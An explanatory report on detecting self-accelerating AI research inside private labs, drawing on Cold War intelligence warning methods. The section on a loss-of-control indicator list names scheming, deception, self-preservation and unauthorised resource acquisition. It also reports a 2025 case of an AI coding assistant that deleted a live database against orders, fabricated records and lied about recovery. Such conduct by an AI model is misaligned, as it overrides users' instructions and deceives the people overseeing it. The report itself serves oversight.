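# Public warning indicators for self-accelerating AI research inside private labs

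## How AI research can speed itself up, and why outsiders see it late

AI research automation means using AI systems to develop AI, which includes writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their existing models for a good part of this work. Better models may speed up the work, which may in turn produce even better models. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an extreme version, an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind.

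A government would want to know early whether such a loop has started and how fast it is running, but private companies hold the best evidence. Even when Anthropic let outside evaluators in during 2026, it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence they had found most informative. Outsiders therefore need indicators, which are observable things, named in advance, that should appear or change if the loop has started. Choosing good indicators requires some understanding of how the loop works.

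### One turn of the loop

Building a model takes engineering (writing the code, running the machines, watching over the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean). AI took over much of the engineering first. A few years ago, a researcher with an idea for a better training method might have spent days writing the code to test it. Now she describes the test, a model writes and runs it, and she reads the result the same afternoon. Each experiment uses as much computing power as before but far less of her time, so she runs more. Some lead to improvements that the company builds into its next model, which can then take over tasks the old one couldn't do.

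Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a small version of this. Staff give each new model some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would get 52 times faster, but it is fair to compare models on the same task.

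As of mid-2026, people still decide what research is worth doing. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

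### When software alone is enough

AI can keep improving AI research without progress accelerating, if each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what it would take for progress to speed up without new chips. They define "software" as everything apart from the hardware: the model's design, the training algorithm, the data, and the prompts and tools around the finished system. They also assume that AI systems can already do all of the research, which goes well beyond what they can do in 2026.

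Their toy model measures progress in papers. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and every later doubling lasts three quarters as long as the one before. Extrapolated literally, that series reaches infinite progress after eight months, which no physical system can do.

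So the outcome depends on whether the effort per doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce. Eth and Davidson put this into a single number, r: how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles once. One more doubling of software then requires 1/r doublings of that total, and it follows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime. Each doubling therefore lasts 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as its predecessor. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates on software alone. With a first doubling of one month, the sequences look like this:

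| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Progress is fast even in the top row. Software doubles in quality five times in about ten months, making it about 30 times better, and the starting point is systems that can already do AI research.

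Nobody has measured r for this situation, so Eth and Davidson start from historical estimates. The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. The central estimate for chess programs was 0.8. After allowing for gains that such efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r lies between about 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing during all the historical progress. Under their assumptions, they put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%.

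The range includes values above and below 1, so it leaves the main question open, and headcount is a crude measure of research effort. The analysis does show that a chip shortage does not guarantee gradual progress. It dates from March 2025, but the figures companies have released since then mostly measure how much work AI does rather than r.

### What could slow it down

The most serious obstacle is computing power for experiments. A million automated researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for machines to test their ideas. Davidson called this the strongest objection in an interview for Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. Labs can work around the shortage with more efficient software, which reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and with small experiments that stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4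 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. No one knows how much these workarounds can help.

Training the largest models also often takes months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. However, the company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs, leaving less for improving the models.

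Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The arithmetic already accounts for this, since it is why the second doubling takes more papers than the first, but r need not stay constant. It must fall to zero as software nears the physical limit, whatever that is. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has raised a related worry that models will run short of data about the real world and reason flawlessly from wrong assumptions. Davidson replies that AI research is an unusual case because the labs generate the relevant data themselves, as records of people doing AI research.

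Slow human decisions also limit the pace. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes half of a week's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole week's work gets done only about 1.8 times faster. A company can loosen the review bottleneck whenever it likes by reviewing less, which is one reason to worry about it.

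### Uplift and acceleration

Because of these bottlenecks, we need separate names for two quantities that press coverage tends to conflate. Uplift is how much more work a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability improvement divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.

Most of the striking numbers from 2026 measure uplift or something close to it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, though the company thinks the true increase was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, the eightfold figure implies that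 AI coding tools have at least doubled a researcher's total output. This is Kwa's personal estimate, and some colleagues disagree with it.

None of these can be converted into an acceleration factor without further assumptions. If a lab has an uplift of four but its next improvement needs four times as much work as the last, its models improve at the old pace and its acceleration factor is 1. A lab that buys three times as many chips and gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1, but its progress may well speed up. Someone who wants to know whether AI research is speeding itself up needs both the uplift and the acceleration factor, and an estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

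### What companies and sceptics make of it

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and said it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI.

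Companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve the term for a process with no human involvement. In the looser sense it is not new, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press, because people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The companies' commercial interests are another reason to treat their claims cautiously. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic issued its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and quoted academics who doubted that the company's call for an option to slow down was sincere.

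The more considered sceptical argument does not depend on anyone's motives. In *What "RSI" means*, Scribner (2026) reported that critics see the progress mainly as automated coding. Thickstun similarly said that attempts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In June, Anthropic addressed a version of this objection, that humans still choose which problems to pursue and that this may be the work that matters most. Its own test of research judgement fits the objection rather well. The models are superhuman at making a given piece of code run faster, but good human choices of direction still usually beat theirs. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this work well.

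### Twenty-five researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews from August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics (from PhD students to professors), and five came from other technology firms and nonprofits.

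They agreed on more than one might expect. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first become very good at coding and then gradually take on research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be the harder part.

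The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. They also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", though almost all favoured more transparency.

The sample was small and not random, so the counts cannot be generalised to the whole field. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Others replied that believers are the ones who join such companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Either explanation would produce the split that Field and colleagues found, and someone without access to the companies' data has little basis for choosing between them.

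### What the lab knows and the public does not

In September 2026 Anthropic conceded the point in the description of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A lab knows at least four things that would help:

- It knows how its unreleased models score on tests. Outsiders usually get scores when a model comes out, by which time staff may have been using it for months.
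- It knows its training efficiency, meaning how much computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. This is where a software-driven speedup would register first. Someone who counts chips and data centres from outside would miss it, and so would a regulator whose rules apply above a set amount of computing power.
- It knows how it divides its computing power between training new models, running experiments and serving customers.
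- It knows how much work its staff hand over. Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, in the sense that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Until the company chose to publish that figure, outsiders could only guess.

Disclosure would not settle every argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not bring experts to agree, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects full automation can read 26% as a quarter of the way there, while a sceptic can reply that the automated quarter was the easiest part.

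The public also sees the models late. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before or without public release, and CSET describes it as common in AI research. The release gap is the time between a model's first wide use inside the company and its public release. In 2025, the researchers who spoke to Transformer thought the gap was modest, with the best internal models about one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said companies weren't releasing more advanced models because they didn't have them.

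Claude Mythos Preview made that harder to maintain. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were already answering survey questions about how much they produced with it. The company announced the model in April but declined to release it to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In early June, more than two months after researchers were using it internally, the public still did not have it. Although Anthropic cited safety, the effect on outside observers was the same as if it had withheld the model for secrecy.

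Other motives could widen the gap further. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract reports a broader expectation, held by 17 of all 25 interviewees, that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The most common reason for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model helps competitors. Another, raised in ten, was that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. In ten interviews, people also gave a reason to release models, which was that labs have to show investors revenue and can't sell a model they keep internal.

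That last pressure has done much to keep outsiders informed, but it may weaken. Davidson worries that once internal systems drive most of a lab's progress, keeping the best model private could be worth more than selling it. The delay between internal use and public release would then grow as research sped up, and even a constant delay hides more progress when progress is faster.

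## How intelligence services build a warning system

Intelligence services have faced a similar problem since the start of the Cold War. The Soviet Union hid its military preparations, so Western analysts had to judge from scattered signs whether an attack was coming. They listed the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, watched for those steps, and tried to warn someone who could act. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains the method. It is a condensed version of a classified handbook written in the early 1970s by Cynthia Grabo, who had specialised in warning for the US government since 1949.

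US agencies drew up their first lists of warning signs around 1948, but North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 still caught them largely by surprise. Within weeks they set up an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, which met at least once a week. For most of its 25 years, the committee had a full-time staff who worked only on warning, as Grabo recalled in *Warning Intelligence* (1987).

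### Writing the list

Intelligence analysts define an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take when preparing to attack. An indication is an observation that bears on what the adversary is about to do. For example, "the army calls up its reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district got their call-up papers on Tuesday is an indication. Analysts write the indicators down first because anyone who picks the signs afterwards can always find some that fit.

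The items on an indicator list come from three sources. The first is logic, since any army must stock up on supplies, move its forces or put them on alert, and give the order to attack. The second is knowledge of the particular adversary. If a unit plans to take trucks from local businesses when it mobilises, it will very probably take them before it fights. The third is the adversary's behaviour in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because the purpose of the preparations is then clear.

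Analysts make each item on the list specific, so "mobilisation" may become a dozen or more entries. Even a major attack will involve only a small fraction of the list, and collectors will see only a fraction of that. Analysts also include steps they don't expect to detect, in case a collector happens to see one. They used to sort the items into long-range and short-range preparations, but they stopped because the timing varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May, whereas the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only days.

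Grabo wrote that collectors in the field were supposed to look for the items on the indicator list, but in practice it was one more document to keep in the safe. They needed to know exactly what to look for in their own area, and she thought short lists for particular cities might serve them better. She also insisted that nobody had ever produced a warning by ticking off items. Much of the benefit comes from compiling the list, which forces analysts to work out in detail what steps the adversary would take.

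### Knowing what normal looks like

Armies move troops and call up reservists in peacetime too, so a report of either means little until an analyst compares it with a baseline of normal activity. Preparations for war also include steps that exercises leave out. For example, if the law limits peacetime recalls of reservists to three months and the army keeps them longer, the government may have issued secret wartime orders.

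A baseline can also give false comfort. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reports every day that the situation is normal will usually be right, even with no information. A long run of correct all-clears is therefore weak evidence that the analyst would notice an attack.

The tool she valued most was a simple chronology. The analyst enters every unusual event or rumour under the date it happened, which may be months before anyone reported it. Events that seemed unrelated when the reports arrived may turn out to have begun in the same week. An outsider following AI labs could do the same. If a company said in June that its staff had been using a new model since March, the entry would go under March.

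Warning analysts also treat what they can prove as the minimum. An analyst who keeps the official count of enemy units wants evidence for each one before adding it, but a warning analyst who learns that one unit near the border has received its ammunition will assume that others probably have too. This leads to some errors, but waiting for proof can take far too long. US analysts needed ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam. After that, they rarely needed more than two months to accept the arrival of later regiments.

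Some signs deserve more weight because they are expensive to fake. A government that only wants to bluff is unlikely to call up half a million reservists when it can make threats on the radio.

### Capability, intention and time

An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should judge only an enemy's capabilities, never his intentions. Grabo thought this sound advice for a commander in the field, who must prepare for whatever the enemy can do, but governments also want to know what will happen. She pointed out that capability isn't always easier to judge than intention. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam clearly intended to send supplies through Laos to its forces in the South, but it was very hard to estimate how much got through.

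Her answer was to infer intention from capability. States seldom pay for a huge military build-up without expecting to use it, so such a build-up is often the best single sign of intention. The inference is still only a matter of probability, because the other side may give in or the government may change its mind.

Strategic warning is the judgement, perhaps weeks or months ahead, that an attack is probable. Tactical warning comes when the attack is imminent or the forces are already moving. The difference matters because it affects lead time, the time between a usable warning and the last point at which action can help. A tactical warning may leave a commander minutes or hours, and a government no time to decide anything. Grabo noted in 1987 that without strategic warning, collectors may not be looking in the right place and people may ignore the last-minute signs.

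Analysts can give strategic warning of an attack without predicting its date. They have a good chance of telling whether an adversary is preparing to attack, but they are less reliable on whether the preparations are complete, and least reliable on when the attack will come. The same order makes sense for AI, where outsiders have a better chance of establishing that AI is speeding up research at some lab than of predicting the month in which the speedup reaches a given level.

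### Getting someone to believe it

A warning is a judgement of probability, and words convey probabilities badly. Sherman Kent, a senior US intelligence analyst, found that even colleagues who had written estimates together disagreed about what "possible" and "probable" meant. One scale that Grabo gives defines "probable" as 60–90%, "even chance" as 40–60% and "improbable" as 10–40%. Using numbers also reveals disagreements between analysts. Grabo wrote that it was not unusual for one analyst to put a threat at 60–80% and another to put it at 10–20%. When they have to explain the difference, they may find that one of them never saw a crucial report.

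Committees can easily hide such a split with vague wording. Both analysts could sign the sentence "It is possible that the adversary is considering an attack," but it gives the reader almost no information. Grabo wanted decision-makers to ask for dissenting views because in past crises a minority had often been closest to the truth. That record comes largely from failures, which are the cases people go back and study. She conceded that the agreed view is probably right more often than not.

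Her best-known principle is that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, who "must know that he has been warned". In November 1950, a US intelligence committee gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention in Korea. The American advance continued, and the Chinese offensive nearly ended in disaster for the US forces. Grabo reasons that the purpose of warning is to make action possible, and a forecast that a commander ignores does not protect his troops. Analysts therefore have to state their conclusion plainly and repeat it. A statement such as "The enemy can attack if he decides to" may reassure a busy official, who takes it to mean that the enemy hasn't decided.

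This principle is useful for designing a warning system because it rules out one that ends with publishing a report. One could still object that it makes analysts answerable for officials who refuse to listen. Grabo partly accepts this objection, since she calls it a combined failure of intelligence and policy when a government could have prevented a disaster and did not.

### Proctor's four functions

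The vocabulary of warning has never been settled. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) reviewed decades of writing on warning, consulted practitioners, and found that people used "strategic" and "tactical" in contradictory ways. Proctor recommends phasing out both terms and dividing warning work by how people come to be surprised. The last column of this table applies that scheme to AI research.

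| Function | Surprise it guards against | Decisions it informs | Question about AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory warning | Nobody had thought of the threat, or it was closer or more dangerous than people believed | What to study and plan for | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Transition warning | A known threat developed at an unexpected time or in an unexpected way | When to start carrying out a plan | Is progress at this lab speeding up? |
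| Dynamic warning | The exact time, place or details were wrong | How to respond in a crisis | Which systems are doing the research this week, and where? |
| Explicit warning | Analysts knew, but the decision-maker did not hear or believe them | All of the above | Does the official who can act understand what is happening? |

Indicator lists belong mainly to transition warning, where analysts follow a known threat as it becomes more likely. Proctor stresses that threats approach at uneven speeds. Some stay distant for years and then arrive very quickly, while others come close and stay there until everyone tires of being on alert. Self-accelerating AI research could arrive suddenly. If r is 3 in Eth and Davidson's model, five doublings of software efficiency could happen between two quarterly reports.

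Proctor also describes a dilemma. Early warnings leave plenty of time to act, but they are ambiguous and so less likely to persuade anyone. By the time the evidence is strong enough, there may be little time left. If the threat is speeding up, waiting for better evidence leaves even less time to act.

Proctor derived the scheme from existing writing and professional opinion, so it organises what practitioners already believe. It is not evidence that services warn better when they divide the work this way, and Proctor presents the models as a basis for further research. For AI, the scheme is most useful for checking whether any job has been left unassigned. A government could fund excellent forecasters and still have nobody following a particular lab, or nobody responsible for getting the minister's attention.

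### A first list for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied the method to AI in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, drew on four closed meetings with people from AI companies, research organisations and universities. The event they want to warn of is loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. They keep the old distinction, so that an indicator is a behaviour that could signal movement towards loss of control and an indication is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

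- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** it finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** it systematically creates false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it seeks access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits.
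- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it learns a goal that works in training but causes harm in new situations.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules in use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list an incident from 2025 as an indication in their category of deception, self-preservation and scheming. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

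The descriptions of the indicators do not specify who should collect each one. Signs of unauthorised resource acquisition include unusual network connections and permission requests, and signs of scheming include gaps in the model's written reasoning. The developer, or the business using the system, holds most of these records. The institute plans to keep monitoring the risk itself.

The list also covers little about acceleration. Recursive self-improvement appears only as a possible future form of drift, in which systems change their own design or training without human direction. The suggested signs are unlogged changes to the model, retraining, and unexpected shifts in its parameters (the numbers set during training). These mostly indicate a system acting without permission, but AI companies approve and keep records of the self-improvement loop they are now building. A lab whose perfectly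 obedient models tripled the speed of its research might trigger none of the seven indicators.

The two dangers are nonetheless connected. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a 2025 paper that names automated AI research outrunning its safeguards as one route to loss of control. Grabo's approach would therefore include acceleration in the list of indicators, as an early step towards loss of control. The seven categories instead describe how a misbehaving system looks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real products. An observer therefore learns little from seeing one, and more from how often it occurs and how much harm it does. Their scale of warning levels partly allows for this, because it rises as incidents spread from the laboratory to ordinary use.

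### What carries over to AI labs

An indicator list for acceleration can start from the same three sources. By logic, if AI is speeding up AI research, models must be taking over more of the work, the lab must be finding computing power for the models' experiments, and new models must be improving faster than before. The companies' plans add items such as OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The third source, experience, offers almost nothing because no lab is known to have gone through a full self-accelerating loop. The list therefore can't be checked against a past case, and Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace one.

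One indicator, for example, could be the release gap, the time between a lab first using its best model internally and releasing it. Analysts would check whether the gap is longer than it was for the lab's earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview would be a possible indication, although Anthropic said it held the model back for safety. An analyst would record both possible explanations, self-accelerating research and safety, and look for other signs that distinguish them. The analyst would also need the date of first internal use, which only the company knows for certain.

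Other parts of the method need to change for AI companies. Warning analysts presume that an adversary is hiding its preparations. AI companies keep secrets from competitors, but they also publish impressive figures about themselves and may gain from exaggerating. An analyst who treated every published figure as a minimum could overestimate a lab's progress. Ignoring what companies say would also be a mistake. In 1965, US analysts were slow to believe Hanoi's public statements about its call-ups, apparently in part because they dismissed them as propaganda, but the statements turned out to be good evidence. Analysts can also look for expensive actions, as they do with armies. Moving chips from paying customers to research is stronger evidence than a press release because the lab gives up revenue to do it.

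A government can also order a company to report, which it can't do with a hostile army. It can demand records, send inspectors and protect employees who speak up. The indicator list then doubles as a draft of the questions to ask. This approach is closer to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. In 1987, Grabo included such checking among the newer kinds of warning problem and thought it best left to specialists. The government would still need outside signs to check whether the company's answers are complete.

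Even an honest AI company may not know whether its research is self-accelerating. A government that has decided to attack knows that it has, and a spy might steal the plan. AI companies announce their intentions, but nobody has measured r, and a lab may be unable to say how much of its progress comes from AI rather than from more chips. This resembles the supply route through Laos, where the uncertainty was about quantity rather than intention. Proctor uses the term "conditional ripeness" for threats that need no hostile intent, where all the elements of a crisis are in place but nobody can reliably forecast what will set it off. In such cases, someone still has to analyse the data that a disclosure order produces.

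Finally, when an invasion happens, everyone can see that the warning was right. But if a lab's progress doubles in speed, experts may still disagree a year later about whether it happened and why. To tell correct warnings from false alarms, whoever runs the warning system has to define the event beforehand, for example as an acceleration factor above 2 for six months, on named measurements and against a stated earlier period.

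## What past surprises and false alarms teach

Indicator lists have a mixed record. The six cases here run from 1941 to 2003. In some, nobody had the decisive information, and in others people had it and explained it away. In two, officials became convinced of a threat that did not exist. These cases illustrate how warning fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because historians study disasters more than quiet successes.

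### Pearl Harbor: buried signals or missing ones

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. American codebreakers had been able to read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which they called PURPLE, since the summer of 1940. After the war, Congress published 39 volumes of hearings on how the attack still came as a surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, began working through them in the mid-1950s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* came out in 1962.

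Roberta Wohlstetter described Pearl Harbor as "an attack presaged by a mass and variety of signals", a line quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. By a signal she meant information that points to what is really coming, and by noise she meant everything else, including information that points somewhere wrong. The signals look obvious now because we know what happened, but in 1941 they were mixed with plenty of noise. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target. Earlier false alarms had also lowered the Americans' guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

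David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that no intelligence the US possessed pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the raid, so the US could not have learned of it from diplomatic messages. In his view, the US failed to collect the information it needed, and better analysis would not have helped.

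The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Many of the signals showed that Japan was about to go to war with someone, and Washington had sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" on 27 November. But the commanders didn't know where or when Japan would attack. Wohlstetter explains rather well why people misjudged the general danger, and Kahn explains why they could not have known the target.

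Both readings apply to AI labs, but to different questions. Outsiders have plenty of material on whether AI is taking over research work, including product releases, job advertisements, staff remarks and company blog posts. Much of it is noise, and skilled analysts could sort it better. Kahn's reading fits the question of whether progress inside one lab has doubled in pace, because the evidence consists of training records and test scores that stay inside the lab. As with the diplomatic traffic, the people who write a company's public statements may not know what the research team measured last week, and hiring more analysts to study those statements won't recover measurements they don't contain.

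### October 1973: the theory that explained everything

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Israeli intelligence analysts had watched both armies mass near the ceasefire lines, but until almost the last moment they judged war unlikely.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence analysts relied on a theory that Israelis came to call "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory rested on good sources and had once described Egyptian thinking accurately. But President Anwar Sadat had since settled for a smaller war that didn't require long-range weapons. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.

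Once analysts held the theory, they could find an innocent explanation for almost every sign. They took the Egyptian build-up for an annual exercise and thought the Syrian one came from fear of an Israeli strike. A day or two before the attack, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. This was much harder to explain, and the analysts lost some of their confidence. By then there was little time to call up the reserves on which Israel's defence depended.

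In the spring of 1973, Egyptian military preparations led Israel to begin an expensive partial mobilisation, but no attack followed. Military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, so the episode raised the standing of the people who would wrongly discount the attack that October. It also made another mobilisation harder to propose. But the lack of an attack doesn't prove that the alarm was mistaken, because an attacker who sees the defender mobilise may wait.

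*Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, in Military Strategy Magazine, recounts how the 1973 attack on Israel spurred the academic study of surprise, including the work of the political scientist Michael Handel. The article returns to his ideas because Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023, almost exactly fifty years later.

People watching AI could form a Concept of their own. Someone who believes that models can write code but that real research needs human ideas can classify each new result as "coding", and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can read each delayed release as the start of one. The Israeli theory at least specified which weapons Egypt was waiting for. The analysts watched for those weapons but made the mistake of not checking often enough whether Egypt's leaders still thought they needed them.

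### Flyorov and the empty journals

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals in 1942 for new work on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

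The inference depended on how physicists normally published. Those of the time published quickly and widely, and Physics Today (1976) reports that they traditionally abhorred secrecy. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics in 1939, so loss of interest was an unlikely explanation for its disappearance from the journals of three countries at once.

The war was a better explanation for the missing papers. Physicists everywhere had moved to military work. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, spent much of 1941 protecting ships from magnetic mines. According to a *Time* report from the period, *The Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. The same report openly announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications. A general drop in physics papers therefore proved little. The complete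 disappearance of one subject was stronger evidence, because the move to war work should have left at least a few papers on it.

Flyorov was right about the Anglo-American bomb, but popular accounts give his letter too much credit. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the first Soviet intelligence reports on foreign bomb work to the autumn of 1941, before he wrote to Stalin. The Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume on 28 September 1942, and the Wilson Center attributes the programme to prodding from both scientists and spies. The silence in physics journals and the stolen documents were stronger evidence together than either was alone, because the same mistake was unlikely to produce both.

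He could infer less about how far each country had got. The German project had begun to stall in 1942, and by 1943 the Germans had effectively sidelined it, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. Yet German physicists published no more than the Americans, who were about to succeed. Silence can reveal that people are hiding work, but it is weak evidence of how well the work is going, and the same limit applies when AI labs publish less.

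### Sverdlovsk: fifteen years of ambiguity

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but secretly built a large weapons programme. Part of it operated under a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. This was good cover because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons.

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak, US analysts went back to the satellite images and intercepted messages they already had from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. US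 agencies concluded that the site had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air.

The evidence fitted the Soviet explanation of bad meat but did not rule out an airborne release of spores. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson studied the case for the CIA in 1980 and thought the Soviet explanation plausible, he said in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, yet people had fallen ill over six weeks, which suggested a continuing source such as refrigerated meat rather than a passing cloud of spores. Meselson noticed that four of the locations he had lay in a straight line, but he attributed this to a highway.

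After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of Russian and American researchers went to Sverdlovsk and traced where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. The textbook had misled Meselson, since inhaled spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. He called the new findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

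Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Researchers published the answer fifteen years after the outbreak. Information about where people had been on a particular day settled the question, and local officials could have collected it in a week in 1979. Soviet authorities instead confiscated hospital records, so the researchers had to rely heavily on interviews and gravestones.

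In the same period, the US government accused the Soviet Union's allies of spraying poison, known as "yellow rain", over Southeast Asia. Meselson was right to doubt the accusation, because the yellow spots were bee excrement. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that he should have trusted the intelligence agencies.

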